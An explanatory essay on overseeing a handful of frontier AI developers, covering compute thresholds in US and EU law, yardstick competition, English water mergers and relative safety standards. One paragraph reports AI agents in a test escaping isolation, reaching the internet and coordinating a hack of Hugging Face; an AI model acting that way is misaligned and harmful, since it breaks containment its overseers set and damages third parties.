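# Overseeing an industry with only three or four frontier AI developers

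## How many developers are regulated, and why the number matters

Frontier AI developers train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which keeps the field small.

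Governments have begun to regulate these companies because of the harm their models might do. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. California and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union's AI Act covers these companies and others.

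Most regulators oversee far more than three or four firms. A city has thousands of restaurants to inspect, and a tax authority has millions of returns to process. Many standard regulatory tools work only with large numbers of firms or filings, so the number of frontier developers matters. Published counts for the United States range from two to ten.

### What the firm knows and the regulator does not

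A firm knows more about its own costs, risks and efforts than its regulator does, a problem economists call information asymmetry. Suppose a developer reports that a proper test of whether its model can help someone design a pathogen takes three months, and that its safeguards have nearly eliminated the danger. The regulator would like to know whether six weeks would be enough, how dangerous the model still is, and whether the safety team tried hard to break the safeguards. The developer holds nearly all the evidence and has a financial interest in the answers.

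The gap is especially wide in frontier AI because the most capable systems are often out of public sight. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) notes that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A regulator who looked only at released products would have missed the model that most of these agents ran on.

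Developers don't fully understand their models either. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the dangerous properties of AI models remain unclear and disputed, and that reducing this uncertainty is arguably a frontier regulator's main task for now. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, thought rules on testing and risk management were premature and proposed starting with a register. Developers would report each large model's training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it), data, design, test results and safety precautions. This would narrow the gap between what the regulator and developers know, though the regulator would still rely on developers for the information.

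### Counting the firms

Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier model". Some people mean a model at the cutting edge. That edge can be "thin", including only models of unprecedented capability or scale, or "thicker", including systems a little way behind. Others mean any model above a certain level of risk. A cutting-edge definition moves with the field and could cover about three companies indefinitely, whereas the number of firms above a fixed risk threshold tends to grow as the field advances. Toner and Fist preferred the cutting-edge definition, but legislators mostly chose a fixed threshold, defined by computing power and revenue.

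California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A foundation model is one that learns from a broad set of data, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A *large* frontier developer also has annual gross revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of its affiliates. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, thinks affiliates could include major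 investors, so a small laboratory with a rich backer might count as large.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, all frontier developers must publish transparency reports on their models and report critical safety incidents, while large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring frontier developers to have outside experts evaluate their models. Legislators in California and New York considered the same requirement but dropped it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

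CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded that the compute thresholds in the California and New York laws would in practice cover two developers. It relied on Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models. As of May 2026, Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* puts the number of developers at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Only OpenAI appears by name in both accounts. Brookings also places the compute threshold several orders of magnitude above any current training run. If that were right, the law would not currently apply to any developer.

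Two is probably too low. It leaves out Anthropic and Google, and in October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment expected other major laboratories to cross the compute threshold soon. But the compute figures are outside estimates, and only the developers know the true ones, so outsiders can't be sure which firms the law covers.

New York's register should help show how many developers are regulated. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the act's section on registration, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. From 1 January 2027, the state's new AI office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The office opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny reported two days later that neither the law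 nor the state's announcement named any company. A company that should file and doesn't faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any other liability under the act. A full year's penalty would be $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, so the completeness of the list will depend a good deal on companies' willingness to file.

The European Union sets a lower threshold. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, or if the European AI Office designates it. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimate that about fifteen models were between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May 2026, which brings the total above the European threshold to about eighteen.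 The number of companies is smaller, since one company often has several models. The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* refers to a "small number of providers" without giving a figure.

Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of these models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines go up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

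The list of signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice is a poor substitute for an official count. The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories, with xAI signing only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek declined to sign. The list leaves out companies that refuse to sign, although the Act's binding duties still apply to them, and it can include providers whose models carry no systemic risk, because two of the code's three chapters are open to them.

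Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that any training-compute threshold will identify the right firms. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved on earlier models largely by using more computing power to answer each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below a 10^26 threshold. It is also unclear whether the total should include the computing power used to produce artificial training data or a failed run that the developer had to restart, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever answers kept them under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead identify firms directly, for example by their yearly spending on AI research or computing power. They count five to ten American frontier developers. Others who write about supervising the industry say three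 to six, which seems to reflect a narrower definition of the frontier more than disagreement about the companies.

No single count is correct for every purpose.

| What a regulator wants to know | How to count | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose next public model may do something no model has done before? | Strongest public models | Three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Who owes the full duties in California and New York? | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Two (CSIS) to eight (Brookings) |
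| Who owes the systemic-risk duties in the EU? | 10^25 operations, or designation | About eighteen models from a "small number" of providers |
| Which American firms work at or near the frontier? | Judgement about money, chips and staff | Three to six, or five to ten (Ball and Ramakrishnan) |

Three developers are close enough to the frontier to be judged against one another, or four if xAI qualifies based on its use of computing power. Adding a firm that is a year behind wouldn't provide much evidence about how to handle a frontier model.

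### What a large population gives a regulator

The first benefit of having many regulated firms is that the regulator can compare them. Suppose a developer says that a pathogen test needs three months. If two hundred other firms ran the same test, the regulator could look up how long they took and ask any firm that needed twice the usual time to explain why. It could do this without understanding the test very well. With only three developers, the regulator can check the claim against just two others.

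Having more firms also gives a regulator more events to learn from. Suppose each firm has a certain kind of serious accident once every hundred years on average. An industry of a thousand firms would have about ten such accidents a year, enough to show before long whether a new rule had halved the rate. An industry of three firms would have one about every thirty-three years, and no AI developer's technology stays the same for even three years.

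When an industry has many firms, drafters can also write rules without any particular firm in mind. Those who write a hygiene code for ten thousand restaurants can't know most of the owners, and the owners can't easily claim that the code singles them out. In frontier AI, by contrast, drafters know roughly which developers each threshold will cover. CSIS infers from the cost thresholds in a Michigan bill that its drafters were targeting a single model, R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

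Each of these methods compensates for information asymmetry by letting a regulator oversee firms without knowing much about any one of them. All of them become less effective as the number of firms falls.

### Watching each firm closely

A regulator with few firms to oversee can get to know each one. Regulators of the largest banks and of nuclear plants assign permanent staff to a single company or site, which would be impossible for restaurants because there are so many. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. A staff of 160 would provide sixteen people per provider if there were ten providers, but only one person for about every six if there were a thousand.

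Such teams mostly don't exist yet. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The act charges the office's costs to the large developers in proportionate shares, and a handful of companies with revenues above $500 million each could pay for a sizeable staff. But they would be the office's only funders, so the departure of one would leave a budget shortfall.

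### Why the count may change

A given level of AI capability gets cheaper to reproduce over time. The price of computing power falls, so more companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and better methods achieve the same result with fewer operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that AI systems may themselves discover more efficient designs, which would make a compute threshold an even worse guide to capability. Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading American companies. A dangerous capability that three companies have today may therefore be available from many sources within a year or so, including some that no American state supervises.

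The laws allow for some of this. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions in SB 53, and the European AI Office can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that covering more developers would pull scarce expertise away from the most advanced systems. The staffing figures support their concern, since the same 160 officials spread over thirty providers would be about five for each.

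The number of leading developers could also shrink. If the cost of staying in the lead keeps rising, one of the three may merge with a rival or fall behind, leaving only two.

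## Yardstick competition and what it needs from numbers

When a regulator asks a company what a job should cost, the answer will usually be too high. The regulator can instead ignore the company's own costs and pay it according to what the same job cost its peers. Economists call this yardstick competition, and they call the firms that supply the figures comparators. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) showed why it should work. In theory, the regulator needs only a few firms.

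### Why a firm can't profit from its own waste

Shleifer starts from a company with a monopoly over some territory, whose regulator sets its price to cover its costs. If the company finds a way to save £1, the regulator lowers the price by £1, so the company has little incentive to look for savings.

Suppose two identical water companies each supply 100 units a year at a cost of £10 a unit. Either can cut its unit cost by x pounds by investing 25x² pounds, so each further cut takes more investment than the last. The first £1 cut takes £25 of investment and saves £100. The second takes another £75 and also saves £100. The third would take another £125 to save £100, so the efficient choice is a cut of £2, to £8 a unit.

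If the regulator simply covers each company's costs, a company breaks even whether it makes this cut or not. Under Shleifer's scheme, the regulator instead sets company A's price equal to company B's unit cost and adds a payment equal to B's investment. It treats B the same way, using A's figures. Suppose B has made the efficient cut. A then receives £800 from its customers and £100 towards investment, and nothing it does can change that £900 total. A spends £1,000 if it does nothing, £925 if it cuts its unit cost by £1, £900 if it cuts it by £2, and £925 if it cuts it by £3. A therefore does best by making the efficient £2 cut, which lets it break even, whereas doing nothing loses it £100. If A wastes £50, its owners lose £50 because its price doesn't change.

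With n companies, the regulator uses the averages of the others. Write c for a firm's own unit cost, R(c) for the investment needed to reach it, C and T for the other firms' average unit cost and average investment, and q(C) for the quantity customers buy at price C. The firm's profit is

(C − c) × q(C) + T − R(c).

The firm controls only its own cost, c, so it keeps every pound it saves. It invests until another pound of investment would save only a pound across everything it sells.

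The firms can't settle at different costs either. If they did, the firm with the highest cost would receive the lowest price, because its price is the average of the other firms' costs and leaves out its own. Customers buy at least as much at a low price as at a high one, so this firm would gain at least as much as any other from a lower unit cost. It would therefore have cut its cost at least as far as the others, and its cost couldn't be the highest. So all the firms end up at the same cost, where price equals cost and every worthwhile saving has been made.

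This argument works for two firms as well as for two hundred. The regulator doesn't need to know how hard it is to cut costs, which the firms would otherwise keep to themselves. But it does have to let a firm lose money. If firm A overspends and the regulator raises A's price to rescue it, A's price depends on its own costs again, and A no longer has the incentive to cut them.

Shleifer thought that Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, had already adopted something very similar. It had begun to pay hospitals a set amount per patient for each diagnosis, based on average costs across the country. But that average covered thousands of hospitals, few of which could noticeably move it.

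### Where small numbers hurt

Firms have good and bad years, partly for reasons they all share. If the price of electricity rises, every water company pays more to run its pumps, and the increase cancels out when the regulator subtracts one company's costs from another's. The cost of a burst main that hits only one company doesn't cancel out, so it distorts the yardstick.

Suppose that luck of this second kind moves each firm's cost independently, with variance σ². The gap between a firm's cost and the average of its n − 1 peers then has variance σ² + σ²/(n − 1) = σ²·n/(n − 1), where the second term is the variance of the peer average. With 18 firms the standard deviation of the gap is 1.03σ, and with four it is 1.15σ, only about 12% larger. Most of the noise comes from the firm's own luck, which extra peers don't reduce. If firms really were identical, a regulator with four of them would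 be nearly as well off as one with 18.

The firms being compared aren't identical. A water company that serves scattered villages needs more pipe per customer than one that serves a town. Shleifer's scheme extends to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, but the regulator must first work out how much each difference costs. Having only a few firms to compare causes the most trouble at this step.

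If costs depend on a company's size and how densely its customers live, the regulator fits an equation with three unknowns: a starting level (the intercept), the effect of size and the effect of density. Each unknown uses up one firm's worth of information, and what remains is called the degrees of freedom. There are 15 degrees of freedom with 18 firms, but only one with four firms.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 standard errors on either side of an estimate with 15 degrees of freedom, and 12.7 with only one. Suppose the regulator estimates that a sparse territory adds £20 to the cost of serving each household, with a standard error of £5. With 18 firms (15 degrees of freedom), the interval runs from about £9 to £31. With four (one degree of freedom), it runs from about −£44 to £84, so the regulator couldn't tell whether sparse territories cost more or less to serve. The standard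 error would also be about twice as large with four firms as with 18 equally varied ones, so with both effects the interval would be nearly 13 times as wide.

| Number of firms | Standard deviation of a firm's gap from its peers | Each peer's share of the target | Degrees of freedom with an intercept and two cost drivers | Standard errors on each side of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.03σ | 6% | 15 | 2.1 |
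| 10 | 1.05σ | 11% | 7 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.10σ | 20% | 3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.12σ | 25% | 2 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 1.15σ | 33% | 1 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 1.22σ | 50% | 0 | No interval possible |

In this simple case, going from 18 firms to ten makes little difference, but the method stops working between six firms and four. With three firms, the equation fits every firm's costs exactly, so each firm looks as efficient as it should be, however much it wastes. With four, fitting the equation's three unknowns still absorbs, on average, three quarters of the variance that the cost drivers don't really explain, including the part due to waste. With 18 firms, it absorbs one sixth.

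The regulator could collect more years of data, which helps with luck because good and bad years average out. It helps much less with density, because a territory's density barely changes from year to year. Five years of figures from four companies give 20 observations, but still only four densities to learn from. Alternatively, the regulator could adjust for just one difference between firms. That would leave two degrees of freedom instead of one, but any firm with costs that the equation leaves out would have a legitimate complaint.

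With few firms, each firm's spending also has a larger effect on its peers' targets. If one of four similar companies overspends by £30 million, the targets of the other three rise by £10 million each. With 18 companies, each of the other targets would rise by less than £2 million.

### Common owners and collusion

Shleifer's argument assumes that each firm looks after its own profit, which is less true when firms share an owner. Suppose one owner holds two firms of equal size and lets the first waste £1. The second firm's price rises because the first is one of its peers. The owner gets back about 6p in an industry of 18 firms, 33p in one of four and 50p in one of three. If the industry consists of only those two firms, the owner gets back the full pound and the yardstick has no effect.

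Separately owned firms could agree to keep costs high. In the earlier example, A and B might both stay at £10 a unit. Neither would make a profit on paper, but managers would avoid the work of cutting costs, and some of the £10 might pay for things they enjoy. Each firm would be tempted to cheat, since secretly cutting its cost to £8 would bring in an extra £200 for an investment of £100. The agreement can last only if the firms expect to deal with one another for a long time, as regulated monopolies usually do, and can punish a cheat later.

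Research on yardstick competition gives surprisingly little support to the idea that three firms would collude more easily than 18. In *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition*, Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2017) found that adding more firms of equal size may make collusion easier in theory, and the effect in their laboratory experiment was even stronger than the theory predicted. The theoretical result looks fragile. In a 2014 version of the paper, the number of equal firms made no difference in the model, although the experiment already pointed towards more collusion with more firms.

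The kind of yardstick is probably the explanation. Under a uniform yardstick, every firm receives the industry's average cost, including its own. A firm that saves £1 therefore lowers its own price a little, and keeps 50p of the saving if there are two firms, 75p if there are four and 94p if there are 18. With more firms, competition is stronger when nobody colludes, so firms have more to gain by agreeing not to compete. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, an earlier experimental paper from Tilburg University, starts from the same idea that the less firms earn when they act independently, the more a scheme should tempt them to collude.

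Experiments on ordinary markets, where firms choose how much to produce, also suggest that incentives matter more than the number of firms. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* varies group size while holding the incentive to collude constant, and reports that group size had no direct effect on average output or profit.

Differences between firms seem to make collusion harder. *The effect of industry structure and yardstick design* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2013) reports an experiment in which participants played firms that set their costs in each round and could talk to one another. Collusion was rarest, and prices lowest, when the firms had unequal market shares. The number of firms had a smaller effect on prices. Among the yardstick designs, prices were lowest when each firm's yardstick left out its own cost, as in Shleifer's scheme, and highest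 when the regulator used the best performer as the yardstick for everyone.

This evidence comes from laboratory games, and a real cartel also has to worry about lawyers and a regulator. Still, it suggests that similar firms, which are the easiest to compare, are also the most likely to collude. Collusion is less likely among firms that differ, but the regulator then has to adjust for the differences, and it can't do that reliably with only four firms.

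### What one lost comparator cost in English water

The water industry of England and Wales is the best example of how much a regulator loses when it has one fewer company to compare, because the law there requires someone to assess that loss. The government privatised the industry in 1989, and each company has a monopoly over household supply in its own region. Ofwat, the economic regulator, sets price limits every five years, largely by comparing the companies. When two sizeable companies merge, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must consider whether losing an independent company harms Ofwat's ability to make comparisons.

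In April 2015 Pennon, the owner of South West Water, bought Bournemouth Water, a company with less than a tenth of South West's turnover. The purchase reduced the number of companies Ofwat could compare from 18 to 17. At its 2014 price review, Ofwat had used statistical models, some with 26 variables, to predict what each company ought to spend. It divided actual by predicted costs to give each company an efficiency score, then set the target at the upper quartile, between the fifth and sixth most efficient companies, which was 93.47% of predicted costs.

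The CMA's report, *Pennon Group and Bournemouth Water* (2015), separately assessed two ways the merger could do harm. The merger might make Ofwat's models less precise, and it might remove an unusually good performer that made the target demanding for the other companies.

The CMA measured precision by calculating how far the models' predictions would move if they were off by one typical error. The average was 4.90% of a company's costs with 18 companies and 5.08% with 17. That 0.18 percentage point increase is a loss of about 4% of the models' precision, equivalent to about £350,000 a year for the average company or £6.3 million for the industry, which had wholesale revenue of about £5.2 billion. The CMA warned against treating these sums as a cost to customers, since a less precise model can set an allowance too low as easily as too high.

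Under the simple formula for identical firms, going from 18 firms to 17 adds less than 0.2% to the noise in the gap between a firm and its peers. The CMA's 4% figure measures something slightly different, but it is about 20 times as large. This is probably because Ofwat's models had to adjust for so many differences between companies.

Everyone involved found the loss hard to measure. Ofwat put it at 7.5%, using the same £6.3 million but as a share of the industry's estimated inefficiency instead of its costs. Pennon reran the models with the merged company in place of the two separate ones, and on average they appeared to become more precise. The CMA gave this no weight. The models estimate inefficiency as the part of a company's costs they can't explain, so the estimate also includes ordinary error. Removing an exceptionally efficient company makes the remaining ones look more alike, which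 can be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

The second kind of harm looked more serious at first, because Ofwat had ranked Bournemouth first for efficiency and South West second. If the two had merged before the 2014 review, the target would have been about 0.65 percentage points easier, which Ofwat thought could have cost customers £112 million over five years. But the merger's actual effect would begin only at the next review, in 2019, and by then the rankings would have changed. The CMA's preferred estimate of the future cost was about £9 million over 25 years, and a second method, to which it also gave some weight, produced an estimate of zero.

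The estimates fell so far mainly because Bournemouth probably should not have ranked first. One of Ofwat's models predicted what companies would need to spend to keep supply in line with demand. According to Pennon, its prediction for Bournemouth was about ten times what the company actually spent, which made Bournemouth look very efficient. Pennon calculated that correcting this would have put Bournemouth sixth or eighth, outside the top quarter. Its average rank between 2000 and 2009 had been twelfth. So even with 18 companies and elaborate models, a flaw in one component could rank a middling company first.

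The CMA also expected slightly weaker targets for water quality complaints, interruptions to supply and customer service. It judged none of these effects significant, alone or together, and cleared the merger in November 2015. Ofwat hadn't opposed the merger but had wanted conditions attached. The CMA could consider conditions only if it found that the merger harmed comparisons.

The inquiry didn't settle how many comparators are enough. The CMA's guidance says no minimum can be stated, because the answer depends on which companies merge. Pennon pointed out that Ofwat already managed with ten comparators for sewage treatment. Ofgem, the energy regulator, told the inquiry that it could compare four gas distribution companies and six electricity distribution companies, though with difficulty and only by combining several kinds of evidence. The CMA declined to consider the possible effects of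 further mergers. Ofwat had argued in its *Response to the CMA's provisional findings* that the loss of precision from successive mergers isn't linear, so mergers that look harmless individually may be harmful together.

### Bristol Water and the price of one place in the ranking

In June 2021 Pennon bought another company, Bristol Water, which was about a third the size of South West Water. This time Ofwat (2022) concluded in its formal opinion that the merger would harm its ability to regulate.

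By then comparisons determined more than 80% of the industry's costs, and each company's exact rank mattered a great deal. At the 2019 review Ofwat had used the fourth most efficient water company and the third most efficient wastewater company as its benchmarks, which cut about £1.2 billion from the costs it allowed the industry. If it had moved one place down each ranking, the cut would have been about £450 million, a difference of about £750 million.

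Ofwat's main objection, though, concerned individual companies rather than the industry's total. Its models relied on each company's scale, population density, terrain and the difficulty of treating its water. Bristol has a fairly dense population for its size, and without it Ofwat expected to estimate the effect of density less accurately. Ofwat would then allow some companies too little money and others too much, for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. A company allowed too little may neglect its pipes, while customers of a company allowed too much pay extra and get nothing for it. Outsiders can't judge how large the errors would have been, because Ofwat removed the figures from the published opinion.

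Pennon's consultants, Oxera, had argued that Ofwat could lose several more companies without much harm, and Pennon suggested that as few as six might be enough. Some of Oxera's results even showed the models becoming more precise as companies disappeared. Ofwat put this down to overfitting, the problem described above for three firms and three unknowns. It gave the example of a straight line drawn through two companies' costs, which would fit both perfectly but wouldn't show whether either was efficient. An inefficient company would then get an allowance that matched its past costs, including the inefficiency.

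Another part of Oxera's analysis found that the merger would probably make the target tougher and so benefit customers. Ofwat replied that the method was almost bound to produce this result. Three quarters of companies fall short of an upper-quartile target, so a company picked at random probably does too, and removing it raises the standard for the rest. By that logic most mergers would improve regulation, which Ofwat rightly found hard to believe.

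Andrew Smith, a professor at the University of Leeds who advised Ofwat, criticised Oxera for focusing on the industry's total allowance, and thought that analyses of earlier mergers had also paid too little attention to how a regulator builds its models. Before a regulator can treat the unexplained part of a company's costs as inefficiency, it has to find an equation that the industry accepts as a fair account of its costs. Smith noted that Ofwat had already had to compromise because it had so few companies, and that more flexible equations would use up degrees of freedom it couldn't spare. When a company has few close peers, it can be hard to tell whether its costs are high because it is inefficient or because of its size or density.

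Ofwat's estimate of the cumulative damage is less convincing. It put the loss of precision from each merger it had assessed at 1% to 2% of the industry's cost allowance, and the loss from going from 20 companies to 15 at up to 10%, which would be £4 billion on an allowance of £40 billion. But the CMA's figure for Bournemouth, £6.3 million a year, was only about 0.1% of wholesale revenue, so the two bodies were evidently measuring different things. Ofwat also had an obvious interest in keeping its comparators, and Pennon had an obvious interest in a merger that removed one. It is much better established that mergers reduce precision than how much they reduce it.

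The CMA agreed that there was a realistic prospect of harm and settled the case by accepting undertakings from Pennon on 7 March 2022 (CMA, *Pennon Group plc / Bristol Water Holdings UK Limited merger inquiry*, 2021). Pennon promised to keep reporting past and forecast costs, and the features that drive them, separately for Bristol and South West so that Ofwat could keep separate wholesale price controls for the two.

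This handles density fairly well, since Bristol's streets are just as crowded under a new owner and the figures still show what it costs to supply them. But it does little for independence, because one management now decides how hard to look for savings in both areas. The CMA's own guidance says that companies under common ownership can be expected to behave in ways that benefit their owner. Ofwat still gets figures for Bristol, but they no longer reflect a separate attempt to run a water company well.

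A similar case followed in January 2024, when Pennon bought SES Water, which supplies about 750,000 customers south of London. Before the CMA had finished its first-stage investigation, Pennon conceded that the merger might harm comparisons and asked to go straight to discussing a remedy, according to the CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024). Morningstar's *UK CMA may clear Pennon acquisition of Sutton & East Surrey* reports that Pennon again offered separate reporting.

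### Turning away from the yardstick

England and Wales still had 16 water companies in 2024, about five times as many as there are leading AI developers. By then the debate was about whether Ofwat relied too much on comparing companies, no longer about whether it had enough of them to compare.

Ofwat's opinion on the Bristol merger described South West Water as the worst company in the industry for pollution incidents from wastewater, even though its low costs had helped to set the efficiency target at two price reviews in a row. Ofwat did set separate targets for pollution, and the company's low spending on water supply may not have caused its sewage problems. But a yardstick rewards a company for what the regulator measures. If a company can save money by putting off repairs that nobody is checking, it will look efficient for years, and its peers will come under pressure to match its costs.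 If all the companies put off the same repairs, the regulator won't find out by comparing them.

In 2024 the government asked Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to lead an Independent Water Commission. Its final report, in July 2025, proposed merging Ofwat with the regulators of drinking water and the environment. The new body would take what the Commission called a supervisory approach, working much more closely with each company and judging it on its own circumstances, as bank supervisors do. In a January 2026 White Paper, the government accepted many of the recommendations. Both the Commission and the government argued that regulators had relied too heavily on benchmarking and needed to know more about individual companies.

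In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee tentatively supports the plan for a single regulator and wants the new system in place by 2030. The committee also wants better checks on the data that companies supply, and worries that officials who work so closely with companies will come to adopt the companies' views.

None of this is law yet. The government had promised a Water Bill by the end of 2026, and on 2 December the opposition Liberal Democrats called for the environment secretary, Angela Eagle, to resign if it failed to appear (*DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*). Until Parliament passes a bill, Ofwat remains the regulator, and the price limits it set by comparing companies stay in force.

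## Judging AI developers against one another

The simplest rule a regulator could take from yardstick competition is a relative standard, which would require each AI developer to be at least as careful as its rivals. An absolute standard sets a level of care that every developer must meet, whatever its rivals do. For example, a regulator might forbid the release of any model that gives a beginner a realistic chance of making a pathogen.

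Regulators can judge firms' costs by comparing them with one another, but the argument for why that works doesn't apply to safety. A relative standard is still tempting because nobody knows exactly how safe is safe enough, and a regulator who compares developers doesn't have to work it out.

### Why a safety yardstick can slide downwards

Under Shleifer's scheme, a water company that cuts its costs keeps the saving, so both the company and the regulator want lower costs. An AI developer can also save money, and release its model sooner, by cutting its safety work. But it bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong, because most victims of a pandemic or a large cyberattack would have no dealings with it. It will therefore tend to do less safety work than the public would want, and comparing it with rivals that have the same incentive doesn't correct this.

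Suppose three developers each spend $100 million a year on safety, and the regulator requires each to spend at least as much as the other two averaged the year before. All three comply, but they would also comply if each spent $10 million every year.

Now suppose developer A cuts its spending to $70 million and keeps it there, treating any fine as a business expense. B and C obey the rule but spend no more than they have to. In the second year each must match the average of $70 million and $100 million, which is $85 million. In the third year each must match the average of $70 million and $85 million, which is $77.5 million.

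| Year | A's spending ($ million) | B's and C's spending, each ($ million) | A's shortfall against its rivals ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| 3 | 70 | 77.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 70 | 73.8 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 70 | 71.9 | 1.9 |

By the fifth year A looks almost normal, although safety spending has fallen by nearly 30% across the industry. This happens quickly because there are so few firms. Each rival is compared with only two others, one of which is A, so A's shortfall halves every year. In an industry of 18 firms, A would be one of 17, and the shortfall would take more than eleven years to halve.

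Even one year of underspending by a single firm lowers every firm's spending in the long run. If A spends $70 million for one year and then follows the rule again, spending fluctuates for a few years and settles at $90 million per firm. With 18 firms, it would settle at about $98 million per firm.

The same arithmetic applies to increases. If A raised its spending to $130 million and kept it there, B and C would have to raise theirs too. The rule pushes the other firms toward whatever the most determined firm spends, so the result depends on whether that firm wants to spend more than the others or less.

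A regulator could stop the slide by setting a minimum that doesn't depend on how little other developers spend. But that is an absolute standard, so the regulator would still have to decide how much safety is enough. Alternatively, it could reward developers for causing less harm than their rivals, which would restore the incentive in Shleifer's scheme, but catastrophes are far too rare for it to measure that harm. It can measure spending, but money spent on useless tests counts as much as money spent on good ones.

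### What the published rankings measure

The best-known comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, staff used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and how well the company protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

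| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The institute told the experts to grade against absolute standards instead of ranking the companies. Anthropic got the highest grade of the nine, but its C+ means that the experts found it well short of adequate. On preparing for AI systems that might escape human control, no company got better than a D+. The institute also reports that none of the nine ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model, which is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Ranking the companies would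 not reveal this failure, because all nine share it.

Applying the rule from the three-firm example to these scores gives odd results. Meta would pass with a D+ if all nine companies were included, since its 1.32 is just above the other eight companies' average of 1.27. OpenAI would fail if only the top three were included, since its 2.28 is just below the 2.34 average of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The result depends on which rivals the regulator chooses, and with so few developers at the frontier, adding or removing one can reverse it.

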